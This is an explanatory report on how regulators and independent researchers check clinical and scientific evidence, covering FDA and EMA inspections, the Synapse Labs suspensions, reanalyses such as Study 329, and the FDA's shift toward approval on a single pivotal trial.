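Trials in people have their own standard, Good Clinical Practice (GCP), which covers how a team designs, runs, records, analyses and reports a trial, and how it protects the patients. The FDA checks compliance through its Bioresearch Monitoring programme, which dates from 1977. According to the agency's *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021), its inspectors visit sponsors, contract research organisations, ethics boards, animal laboratories and clinical investigators (the doctors who run a trial at a hospital or clinic).

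An inspection begins when the FDA centre responsible for the product sends the inspector an assignment with background material such as the protocol and data tables. According to older FDA instructions, the centre also includes, where appropriate, a sampling plan for choosing which consent forms and case report forms to read. Trial staff use a case report form to record one patient's results for the sponsor.

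The inspector then usually telephones the site to confirm the address and make sure the right people and records will be there. Foreign sites get more warning, because the host country may have to clear the visit. The FDA can also arrive unannounced if it thinks notice would affect the inspection, according to the FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025).

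Much of an inspector's work on site is tracing individual numbers. If the sponsor's data show that a patient's blood pressure fell from 160 to 138, the inspector looks for both readings on the case report form and then in the source document, where they were first written down, such as a hospital chart. University Hospitals' *FDA Inspections Guide* (2025), which an American hospital group wrote for its staff, lists main outcomes, adverse events, protocol deviations and laboratory data as the items that inspectors compare. Inspectors have to check in both directions, because a reading missing from the chart may have been invented, and a heart attack recorded in the chart but missing from the sponsor's data is at least as serious. For electronic records, the inspector can also look at the audit trail, a log of who changed which entry and when.

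Interviews fill some of the gaps left by checking records. A plausible invented weight for a rat looks the same on paper as a real one, but inspectors can uncover the invention by questioning the technician who was supposed to have weighed the animal.

FDA inspectors try to raise problems with the site's managers as they find them. At the end they hold a closing meeting and, if they have found objectionable practices, hand over a list of them on Form FDA 483. The site has no legal duty to reply, but if it does so within 15 business days, the FDA will generally consider the reply before taking further action. The FDA then grades the inspection as "No Action Indicated", "Voluntary Action Indicated" or "Official Action Indicated", and publishes the grade. In serious cases it can send a warning letter, leave the site's data out of its review or disqualify the investigator from further trials.

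Sponsors seldom get these letters. All ten that the FDA sent under this programme in 2025 went to clinical investigators, according to *FDA BIMO inspection trends* by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises drug companies. This is partly because investigators receive most of the inspections, and probably also because the decisions that help a sponsor most, such as the choice of comparison drug, don't break any rule.

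### How many records to read

Inspectors rarely have time to read everything, so they take a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the records is bad and the inspector picks *n* of them at random. Each pick misses the bad records with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* picks miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the inspector wants a chance *c* of meeting at least one bad record, that probability must be no larger than 1 − *c*, which gives

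n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For a 95 percent chance, this comes to 59 records if 5 percent are bad and 299 if 1 percent are. (A handy shortcut is 3/*p*.) The formula assumes that the inspector recognises a bad record on sight, which isn't realistic. If the inspector recognises only half of the bad records, *p* is effectively halved and the sample has to be about twice as large.

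| Share of records that are bad | Records needed if the inspector spots every bad one | Records needed if the inspector spots half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These numbers are for a large pool of records. In a trial with 100 patients, five of them invented, 45 records would be enough. An inspector who finds no problems in 59 records can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of the pool are bad, but a few false records could easily remain.

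Fabrication also tends to cluster at particular sites, which matters more in practice than the size of the sample. If five hospitals in a 100-hospital trial invented all their patients, an inspector who visits three of the 100 at random has a 14 percent chance of picking at least one of the five, and reading more charts at each hospital won't raise that chance. So it makes sense to pick sites by risk, as the FDA says it generally does. But the results are then a poor guide to the other sites, because the inspector chose sites that seemed more likely to have problems.

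### Synapse Labs and the generic medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the EU, but inspectors from national agencies make the site visits. One such visit led to the largest recent case.

Synapse Labs, a contract research organisation in Pune, India, ran bioequivalence studies for makers of generic medicines. These makers don't have to repeat the original trials. They only have to show that their copy delivers the same amount of the active substance into the body as the original. Because they often hire contractors to do this, one contractor's data can support many products.

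Spain's medicines agency inspected Synapse and alerted the EMA, according to a European Commission statement carried by IEU Monitoring (2024). EMA's *Synapse* (2024) reports that the inspection found irregularities in the study data, inadequate documentation and inadequate computer systems for managing the data. In December 2023, the EMA's committee on human medicines recommended that countries suspend the affected medicines. Some of the companies asked for a re-examination, but the committee confirmed its opinion in March 2024. In May, the Commission asked member states to suspend the medicines.

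The review covered more than 400 products, according to *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. Some stayed on the market because there was enough other evidence of bioequivalence. The EMA did not have to prove that any of the rest was defective, because without trustworthy data it had no basis for saying that they worked like the originals.

Suspending a medicine can harm patients who depend on it. According to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024), national authorities may therefore postpone suspension for up to two years where patients need the product, and the companies have one year to submit new data. In the meantime, some patients will be taking a medicine even though the regulator has rejected the only evidence of its bioequivalence. That is probably better than going without, but it is a serious drawback of finding the problem late.

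Inspectors had found similar problems before. At Panexcell, a laboratory in Mumbai, Austrian and German inspectors found samples from different patients that were "exceptionally similar", according to The Pharma Letter's *EMA recommends suspension of Panexcell-tested meds*. After a 2019 FDA inspection raised doubts about Synchron, in Ahmedabad, about 100 generics faced suspension in Europe, according to The Pharma Letter's *100 generics on hold in Europe while Indian CRO is questioned*. In both the Synchron and Synapse cases, one country's inspectors found a problem that affected many other countries.

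BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins’ selective recording that 'compromises' data* describes a more recent American case at a laboratory in Horsham, Pennsylvania, where Eurofins, a large testing company, counts microbes in drugs and their ingredients. This work is quality control, not research, but selective recording could occur in either. Eurofins admitted that some analysts had recorded results selectively, in a pattern going back to February 2025, and an inspector saw a microbiologist fail to record results. Comparing documents could hardly have revealed this, because there was no record of the missing results to compare. Eurofins reviewed its data, interviewed the analysts and concluded that the results were valid. The FDA rejected that conclusion because it rested on the analysts' word and on records that the company had already admitted were unreliable.

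### Fewer inspections and more foreign trials

The FDA carried out 537 clinical research inspections in fiscal 2022, 45 percent below the 2017 peak, although the number of drug applications had stayed about the same. According to GAO (2024), officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of investigators. Government Executive (2024) points out that the programme usually counts its inspections as essential, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. *FDA inspections in hospitals on decline due to shortages* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the FDA also failed to finish about 30 percent of one common type of inspection in the time requested.

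Meanwhile, more trials have moved abroad, where inspections cost more and surprise visits are harder to arrange. In September 2026 the heads of the FDA's drug, biologics, device and cancer centres insisted in *FDA's Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* that the agency must be able to validate a trial's data wherever the trial took place. They promise to inspect more foreign trials, including early-stage ones, and to be more open about sites the FDA cannot get into (summarised in Mondaq's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil And Oversight Tools On Global Clinical Trial Data*). They also complain that some access comes with conditions the agency cannot accept, such as endorsing geopolitical principles unrelated to the inspection.

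The FDA has other motives besides data quality. The same post objects that foreign trials deprive Americans of the chance to take part, and the agency has proposed a discount on application fees for companies that run early trials in the United States. The worry about access is still reasonable, because inspectors cannot verify records they cannot see. Inspections do take place in China. The FDA's file on penpulimab, which it approved in April 2025, includes inspections of three investigators for a trial conducted entirely there.

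### Who hears about the findings

Inspectors' findings rarely reach the journals that doctors and ministries read. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, identified 57 published trials in which the FDA had found significant violations at one or more sites. The violations included falsified or false information in 22 trials and poor record-keeping in 35. The trials had produced 78 articles, only three of which mentioned the violations. Seife found no correction, retraction or expression of concern that acknowledged them.

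The 57 trials are only those that Seife could identify from documents the FDA had heavily blacked out, so the number doesn't measure how common misconduct is. One bad hospital may make little difference to a trial with a hundred, but readers can't judge that if nobody tells them about it. The FDA may also exclude a site's data from its own analysis while the published article keeps them in. The FDA could help at little cost by regularly posting its inspectors' lists of observations, which are now hard to find unless a warning letter follows. According to a Mondaq article, it may start to do so.

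### Is it worth checking every number?

Sponsors also check their own trials by sending monitors to the sites to compare case report forms with hospital charts. This is called source-data verification, and many sponsors have traditionally checked every entry. This is slow and expensive, and there is fairly good evidence that it changes little.

Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, analysed one trial twice, first with the data as originally collected and then after monitors had checked all of it. The monitors found discrepancies in most of the variables, but the main result, the hazard ratio for death, was 1.18 both times (95 percent interval 0.99 to 1.42 before checking and 0.99 to 1.41 after). This ratio compares the death rates of the two treatment groups. Honest mistakes occur about equally in both groups, so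 they mostly add noise.

Tumour response was the exception, which depends on somebody's reading of a scan. Its odds ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.67 after checking, a big change even though both figures favoured the same treatment. The researchers thought a blinded committee reading the scans would deal with this more efficiently than checking every entry.

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz et al., 2014), a larger analysis, covered 1,168 trials. Trial staff corrected 3.7 percent of the data after first entering them, but source-data verification accounted for corrections to only 1.1 percent of all the data. The study came from TransCelerate, a consortium of drug companies that would save money by checking less, but the independent cancer trial supports the same conclusion.

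Both studies describe the effects of ordinary mistakes by ordinary staff, not fabrication, so neither is an argument against inspection. Someone who invents patients can also invent their charts, so every case report form will match its source. Detecting this takes a telephone call to a supposed patient, or a statistician who notices that two people's blood samples are too similar. A sensible sponsor would check the main outcome and the serious adverse events closely, and use the money saved to look harder at sites with odd results.

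### Accurate records of a bad comparison

A trial can pass inspection even if its comparison favours the sponsor. Suppose a painkiller maker tests its new drug against half the usual dose of an old one. If every patient exists and every pain score in the sponsor's data matches the chart, the site will rightly get the best grade, "No Action Indicated".

The regulator's medical reviewers can criticise a trial's design, including the dose, without visiting the site. Inspection does not help with trials that the sponsor never submits, or with conclusions that go beyond the data. ENSSER, a European scientists' network critical of industry testing, and its allies argue that Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) does not guarantee a study's scientific quality. They are right, but GLP was a response to fabricated rat data, and record-keeping rules should not be expected to ensure that a study uses a suitable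 test. If the test itself is in doubt, someone has to run a better one, which is one reason EU law now allows for publicly funded verification studies of food-safety evidence.

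## Re-running the analysis on the raw data

An inspector can match every number in a sponsor's file to a hospital chart and still not know how the sponsor's statisticians analyzed them. Finding out requires a reanalysis, which can take an afternoon or months of reading tens of thousands of pages of patient records.

### Three levels of reanalysis

The least demanding check, called computational reproduction, is to run the original team's code on their dataset and see whether it produces the published numbers. This catches copying mistakes, mixed-up files and numbers that nobody can account for, but it misses bad decisions built into the code, because rerunning the code repeats them.

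The next level keeps the dataset and changes the decisions. Suppose a drug maker gives 200 patients its drug and 200 a placebo. On the drug, 100 improve, 70 don't and 30 drop out. On the placebo, 90 improve, 100 don't and 10 drop out. The analyst has to do something about the dropouts:

| What the analyst does with dropouts | Improved on the drug | Improved on the placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
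| Leaves them out | 100 of 170 (59%) | 90 of 190 (47%) | 0.03 |
| Counts them as not improved | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.32 |

Statisticians have used both methods, but only the first yields a statistically significant benefit. A checker who tries both will learn that the result depends on how the dropouts are handled. A result that holds under many such changes is called robust.

At the third level, the checker rebuilds the dataset from the patients' files. In this example, the files might show that 20 of the 30 people who left the drug group did so because of side effects, which the checker could not learn from the dataset because it lists them as "lost to follow-up".

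### What regulators receive

The FDA has long asked drug makers for data on individual patients, and it requires a standard electronic format for studies that began after December 2016. Its statisticians re-run the company's main analysis and then try others, for instance by accounting for dropouts differently or excluding a hospital that inspectors distrust.

Holding the data also lets a regulator investigate questions that no sponsor asked. In 2004 the FDA was worried that antidepressants might make some children suicidal, so it collected patient-level data from 24 trials by several companies. A group at Columbia University reclassified the possible suicidal events without knowing which treatment each child had received. About 4 percent of the children on antidepressants had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against about 2 percent on placebo. Most of the trials were too small to show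 this difference on their own. The FDA then put its strongest type of warning on the drugs.

European regulators have mostly worked from the company's own account of its trials. EMA (2022) described its committee's clinical assessment as based mainly on clinical summaries and study reports. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, when companies do send data on individual patients, they send PDF listings, which let a reader look up a patient but are hard to analyse statistically. European regulators could already legally request the data, but they seldom had them to hand when an application arrived, and many national agencies lacked people who could analyse them.

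In July 2022 EMA launched a pilot in which companies volunteer structured patient-level data with their applications. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83 percent of respondents saw some added value for assessing medicines, such as fewer questions to send back to the company, and 93 percent saw added value for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Participants also said the agencies needed more statistical programmers, biostatisticians and specialists in modelling how a drug moves through and acts on the body.

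These percentages measure what participants thought of the pilot, not whether it changed any decisions. The pilot also has a selection problem, because a company that doubts its own numbers has little reason to volunteer them. EMA's interim report recommended considering cases where regulators demand the data, and also considering a generic medicine. Including a generic looks sensible after Synapse, but none of the first ten applications was for one. Psarelli's *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (2025) lists six full applications for new authorisations, two for biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs) and two for changes to existing authorisations.

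The pilot had selected thirteen applications by December 2025, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). The HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group, a joint body of EMA and the national agencies, plans to move to systematic submission between 2026 and 2028 for medicines that go through the EU-wide procedure (workplan *Data and AI in medicines regulation*, 2026). In June 2025 Psarelli expected the follow-up report on the pilot at the end of 2026, but the workplan now schedules it for the second quarter of 2027.

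The change accompanies a reform of EU medicines law. The European Commission's proposal would have companies submit patient-level data with every first application for a medicine. Parliament approved the reform on 25 November 2026, as Euronews reported in *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still sign the regulation and the directive, and both take effect 20 days after publication, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*. EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gives 2028 as the year the new rules start to apply.

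Even then, European regulators will probably not re-run every analysis. EMA's interim report proposes simple descriptive analyses for all applications and deeper analysis for some, and Psarelli mentions complex dossiers and companies that do not cooperate. This selective approach seems a reasonable use of scarce statisticians, provided that companies can't predict which dossiers will get the deeper analysis.

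Medical journals usually get less data than regulators do. From 2005 to 2013, *JAMA* required an independent statistical analysis of any paper whose sponsor had taken part in analysing the data. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist who spoke at the National Academies workshop, thought it worth finding out whether the rule had made papers more objective. Wager and colleagues (2010) found that *JAMA* published fewer industry-funded studies after it introduced the rule, so sponsors may have gone to other journals. Journals now commonly require a data-sharing statement, but Redberg said that in industry-funded studies, investigators mostly use it to say that they will not share their data.

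### The air-pollution studies

The best-known reanalysis in environmental policy began with a dispute over confidential health records. In 1993 a Harvard team published the Six Cities study, which followed 8,111 American adults for up to 16 years. After the researchers adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times that in the least polluted. Two years later, a study of about 550,000 adults enrolled by the American Cancer Society found a ratio of 1.17 between death rates in the most and least polluted areas. The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles (those smaller than 2.5 microns) in 1997.

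The limits were expensive for power plants and other industries. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data, and opponents of the rules called the work "secret science", as Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts. The Harvard researchers had promised confidentiality and refused to publish the participants' records. Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute, a research body funded jointly by the EPA and the motor industry, to organise an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society agreed to take part. The institute paid for the work and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a Canadian statistician who had not worked on either study.

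In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), Krewski, Burnett and colleagues began by auditing a sample of the original records and trying to reproduce the published numbers. They found mistakes, including a programming error that had cut off a small part of the follow-up in the Six Cities study. Correcting them raised the ratios slightly, to 1.28 for the Six Cities study and 1.18 for the Cancer Society study.

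In the second stage, they tried other statistical models and added factors that the original teams had left out. The link between fine particles and deaths held up in most of these analyses, but the extra risk was concentrated among people with no education beyond high school. In the Cancer Society data, the estimated risk from fine particles fell markedly once the team also accounted for sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes partly from the same chimneys.

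The reanalysis cleared the original teams of the suspicion that they had mishandled their data, but left open which pollutant did the damage. Arnett (2010), in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards Lung Disease and Mortality*, written for an advocacy group opposed to the rules, still called the association weak. He also objected that such studies estimate exposure for whole groups instead of for each person. That objection is fair, but reanalysis can't address it, because Krewski's team had the same participants and cities and could not go back and measure the air each person had breathed in 1980.

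Longer follow-up added a little evidence. In 2009 the Health Effects Institute published an extended analysis of the Cancer Society study. It confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much more common than earlier estimates had implied, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009). But the analysis covered the same group of people, enrolled from 1982, and used the same basic design.

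### Medtronic's bone protein

In the next case, a company handed over its own data. Medtronic sells rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow, under the name Infuse. Surgeons use it to fuse vertebrae, usually instead of grafting bone from the patient's hip. In 2011 Carragee and colleagues pointed out in *The Spine Journal* that 13 industry-sponsored articles, covering 780 patients who had received the protein, had attributed no complications to it. FDA documents and other studies suggested that complications were common.

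Medtronic, which was also facing questions from the US Senate, gave Yale University about $2.5 million and agreed to supply the patient-level data from its trials. A Yale group led by the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz used the money to commission separate reviews of the data from two teams, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University. Medtronic did not choose the reviewers. Both teams published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in June 2013.

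| Question | York (Simmonds and colleagues) | Oregon (Fu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Do the vertebrae fuse more often than with a hip graft? | Yes, 12 percent more often (interval 2 to 23) | No consistent difference |
| Are patients better off after two years? | Slightly, by too little to matter clinically | No consistent difference |
| Is cancer more common? | Ratio 1.98 (interval 0.86 to 4.54), inconclusive | Ratio 3.45 (interval 1.98 to 6.00), but few cases |

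The teams agreed that patients do about as well with their own bone as with the protein, and that Medtronic's data did not support the favorable account in the early articles. Fu and colleagues went further, concluding that those articles had misrepresented the protein through selective reporting, duplicate publication and underreporting of harms.

A reader of only the Oregon review would conclude that the protein probably raises the risk of cancer, while a reader of only the York review would consider the question open. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the results don't contradict each other. The teams pooled somewhat different sets of trials in different ways, and with so few cancers, those choices affect the result. A single reanalysis would not have shown this, which is the best argument for paying for a second.

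### Study 329

The third reanalysis, which nobody commissioned, was of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) sponsored by SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK. For eight weeks, 275 adolescents with major depression received paroxetine, a placebo or imipramine, an older antidepressant. In 2001 Keller and colleagues published the results and described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents. A writer paid by the company had drafted the article.

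In 2013 a group of researchers proposed asking sponsors to correct misreported trials. If a sponsor did not, outsiders would publish the trial again from its original documents. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329, so Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed it without outside funding and published *Restoring Study 329* in the *BMJ* in 2015. A lawsuit by the State of New York had already made many of the documents public. The team had to negotiate with GSK for access to the patients' case report forms, which they read through a remote viewing system.

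The team analysed the trial according to its protocol, which named two main and six secondary outcomes. Neither drug beat placebo on any of them. On the main depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The 2001 article's claim of effectiveness had depended on four measures that the protocol did not name.

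The bigger change was in the harms. The company had filed several suicidal episodes under "emotional lability", a term that suggests moodiness. Le Noury and colleagues went back to the clinical descriptions and counted 11 adolescents on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, compared with five in the 2001 article. This was the third level of reanalysis, and the team estimated that reading the case report forms of 93 patients, about a third of the total, alone took about 1,000 hours.

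Two members of the team, David Healy and Jon Jureidini, disclosed in the article that they had done paid work for people suing GSK over the drug. This gave them an interest opposed to GSK's, and they had made judgement calls in coding the harms. But the protocol determined how the team analysed effectiveness, and other researchers could apply for the same records. By 2015 the FDA's warning on antidepressants for young people was 11 years old, so the restored trial changed the published record more than medical practice.

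### How often a reanalysis changes the result

Famous reanalyses are not a representative sample, because they drew attention when something was wrong or when somebody powerful hoped it was. *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) reports a search for every published reanalysis of a randomised trial, which found only 37. Thirteen of them (35 percent) led to a different conclusion about treatment. In nine of the 13, the new conclusion was that more patients should be treated, in one that fewer should, and in three that different patients should.

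Reanalyses that confirm the original are hard to publish, so these 37 are a selected group and don't show that a third of trials are wrong. Most were not independent checks, since only five came from teams with no overlap with the original authors. A researcher who reanalyses their own trial and concludes that more people should be treated is doing something rather different from what Krewski did.

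Naudet and colleagues (2018) avoided this selection by starting with 37 trials that the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* had published under policies requiring authors to share their data. They requested the data, obtained adequate data for 17 trials (46 percent), and reproduced all the main results for 14 of those. They found errors in two of the other three, but the conclusions stayed much the same. The third article did not describe its methods well enough for them to repeat the analysis.

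The 14 successes are 82 percent of the 17 trials with available data but only 38 percent of all 37. If the 20 missing trials had also succeeded, the overall figure would have been 92 percent. The gap between 38 and 92 percent comes entirely from missing data, even though both journals had promised readers access. Authors with messy files were probably slower to share them, so the 82 percent is probably a bit too high.

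Economists and political scientists have done this on a larger scale. The Institute for Replication, a network founded by Abel Brodeur, recruits researchers to reanalyze papers from leading journals. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur et al., 2024) reports the results for 110 papers. More than 85 percent were computationally reproducible. About a quarter contained coding errors, not counting trivial ones such as a missing software package. The researchers also ran 5,511 reanalyses using other reasonable analytical choices, and about 70 percent gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

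Some of the missing 30 percent would be expected even in honest work, since a result that only just reached significance will often lose it when an analyst changes anything. But the statistical significance of the new results averaged only 77 percent of the original, even though 52 percent of the new estimates were smaller than the originals, close to the half expected by chance. This suggests that authors tend to publish the versions that look most certain. The papers were mostly academic work with no company behind it, from journals that generally require data and code. Evaluations that a ministry or developer commissions and keeps private may do worse, but outsiders can't re-run them to check.

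### When the reanalyst has a sponsor

A reanalyst makes as many choices as the original statistician, and may also be working for a client. In 2012 two US government institutes published a study of lung cancer among 12,315 workers at eight mines that used diesel equipment. Miners heavily exposed to diesel exhaust died of lung cancer more often. Later that year the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer in humans.

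The National Academies proceedings list three reanalyses of this study, from 2015, 2016 and 2018, by overlapping teams. Industry groups, including engine makers, paid for them. The teams reproduced the original results and then looked for alternatives. The weak point was the exposure data, because nobody had measured diesel fumes in the mines for most of the period. The government researchers had estimated them from engine power and old carbon monoxide readings. The reanalysts estimated them in other ways and adjusted for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. Their estimates of the diesel risk were generally weaker, and some were no longer significant.

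None of this was improper, and radon is an obvious concern in a mine. But somebody who tries enough reasonable analyses of a real effect will usually find one in which it disappears. If ten analyses were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, there would be an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one missed it. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a client who wants to cast doubt on the effect doesn't need every analysis to miss it. A Health Effects Institute panel reviewed the evidence in 2015 and judged the original study good enough for estimating risk.

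As with the original study, the remedy is for the reanalyst to pre-register the analyses and report all of them. Regulators can also apply a cruder test by asking whether the client would have paid for the work if it had expected the opposite answer.

### When the sponsor prepares the data

Facebook provided a clear example of how checkers depend on the data extract a sponsor gives them. Through a partnership called Social Science One, it gave academics a large dataset on how its users had seen and shared web links. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the dataset did not match Facebook's own published report on its most viewed content. Facebook admitted that it had left out American users whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its users in the country. It apologised and blamed a technical mistake.

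Some researchers had been working with the data for well over a year. Re-running each other's code would have given them the same wrong answers, because everyone had the same file. The mistake came to light only because there happened to be a second source. An outsider working from an AI company's test logs would have the same problem if the company had left out some of the runs.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, set up a stricter arrangement for its studies of the 2020 US election. Outside academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, pre-registered the analyses and had the final say over the text of the papers. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics. Only Meta's employees could work with the raw user data, so they ran the analyses. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor whom the project invited as an observer, considered the research rigorous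 but called the arrangement "independence by permission" in *Science* (2023). He did not recommend it as a model, partly because Meta's staff knew what data existed, while the academics could ask only about data they had heard of.

In one of the experiments, the team replaced some users' algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order. Over three months around the election, this did not detectably change their political attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out, also in *Science*, that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the same period, so the algorithm in the comparison group was not the usual one. A perfect reanalysis of Meta's files would have reproduced the published result. To learn how the ordinary algorithm affects people, somebody would have to run the experiment at another time.

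## Repeating the study with a separate team

Audits and reanalyses use existing data. Replication costs far more because it needs new patients or new schools. But it can reveal that a result was due to chance or that a treatment works only when its developer delivers it, neither of which is visible in the original records.

### What new data can catch

Biogen, an American drug company, tested its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in two trials of identical design that ran at about the same time. In one, called EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less than patients on placebo, a statistically significant difference. In the other, ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 2 percent more than those on placebo. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, the drug would have looked effective even to inspectors who checked every number against the patients' records. The FDA approved it in 2021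 anyway, because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, but Biogen gave it up in 2024.

The developer of a school programme or parenting course often trains the staff itself and visits regularly. Later buyers rarely get that much support, so a programme can work with the developer's help and fail elsewhere. An early trial of Philosophy for Children, a classroom discussion programme, covered 48 primary schools in England. Its evaluators reported in 2015 that pupils had made about two months' extra progress in reading and maths. A later trial in almost 200 schools found no benefit. Independent evaluators ran both trials, so a sponsor's influence is not the obvious explanation. The first result may have been luck, or the programme may have become less effective as it spread, and we can't tell which from these two trials alone.

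### The chance of being fooled twice

A useless drug has a one-in-forty chance, or 2.5 percent, of showing a significant benefit in a single trial. If a second trial is independent of the first, the chance that both show a benefit is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625. That is about 6 in 10,000 instead of 250 in 10,000, the comparison that Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, also make. (Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products.)

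A second trial adds little when the drug was already likely to work, and a great deal when it was not. Suppose that drugs entering late trials have the same odds as the parenting courses, so that 300 in 1,000 work, and that a trial detects 80 percent of those. If only a significant benefit counts as a pass, 240 working drugs and about 18 useless ones pass one trial, so 93 percent of the drugs that pass work. After two trials the share is 99.8 percent. If only 50 of the 1,000 work, the share is 63 percent after one trial and 98 percent after two. However, a fifth of the working drugs that pass the first trial will fail the second by chance.

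The calculation assumes that the company reports every trial. If a company runs ten trials of a useless drug and submits only the best two, it has about a 2.5 percent chance of getting two positive results, the same as the chance of one positive result from a single trial. A two-trial rule therefore gives little protection unless the regulator knows about all the trials.

The calculation also assumes that the trials share no flaw. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the sponsor's design is slanted, for instance because patients get too little of the rival drug. Suppose also that a slanted design makes a useless drug look good in 80 percent of trials. If the sponsor uses one design twice, the chance that a useless drug passes both trials is

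0.10 × 0.8² + 0.90 × 0.025² = 0.0646

or 646 in 10,000.

| Evidence behind the product | Useless products that pass, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One trial with a sound design | 250 |
| Two trials with sound designs | 6 |
| One sponsor's trial, 10% risk of a slanted design | 1,025 |
| Two sponsor's trials sharing that design | 646 |
| One sponsor's trial with that risk, plus a separate team's sound trial | 26 |

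The second trial cuts the number of useless products that pass by a factor of 40 if the designs are sound, but by less than half if the trials share a design that may be slanted. The 10 percent and 80 percent figures are invented for the example, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even if only one design in a hundred were slanted, 70 useless products in 10,000 would pass both trials, more than ten times as many as with sound designs.

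The last row applies only if the separate team chooses its own design. A team that copies the sponsor's protocol, perhaps to make the results comparable, also copies any flaws in it. Likewise, an outsider who repeats an AI benchmark with the developer's harness keeps any flaws in that harness.

### How many trials the FDA expects

In 1962 Congress required drug makers to show that their drugs work through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". For decades the FDA took the plural to mean at least two trials. A 1997 law let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or trials of the same drug in a related disease. The FDA did this more and more often. According to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026), roughly 60 percent of the first-of-a-kind drugs the FDA approved over the previous five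 years had relied on a single study. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed all the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017 onwards, approvals were most often based on a single study. Industry sponsored a growing share of the studies, and the US National Institutes of Health supported fewer.

In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. They argued that the two-trial rule suited a time when companies knew little about how the compounds they tested worked. They wrote that a company can now often show that a drug reaches its target and changes the disease on the way to helping the patient, and that a pivotal trial, the kind on which approval rests, costs $30 million to $150 million. The FDA may still ask for two trials where the drug's mechanism is vague, the outcome is short-term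 or indirect, or the first trial has some weakness.

One strict trial can protect against a lucky result as well as two ordinary trials can. Suppose the FDA required a result so clear that a useless drug would reach it only 6 times in 10,000. A company could keep its 80 percent chance of success with a working drug by enrolling about 2.1 times as many patients as in an ordinary trial. Two ordinary trials need about as many patients in total, but the same drug would have only a 64 percent chance of passing both.

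Prasad and Makary also warn that two badly designed trials can give "false assurance", as the table shows. They propose that FDA reviewers examine the design of the one remaining trial more closely. That will catch flaws a reviewer can recognise, but a second trial with a different design also protects against flaws nobody has thought of.

In June 2026 the FDA published a revised draft of its guidance to companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*. The draft warns that two identically designed trials may share any bias in the design, and that positive results from two different trials may be more persuasive. One of its examples is a diabetes drug, which a company could test in patients who receive only diet and exercise therapy and again in patients already taking two or three other drugs.

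The draft still keeps one trial as the normal route. It generally requires either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong confirmatory evidence. A highly persuasive trial should typically enrol a broad range of people at several sites, give consistent results across them, and measure something that matters to patients, such as deaths. The FDA also says that the usual significance threshold may be too lax for a single trial of a drug with poor prospects, as the example of long-shot drugs above suggests.

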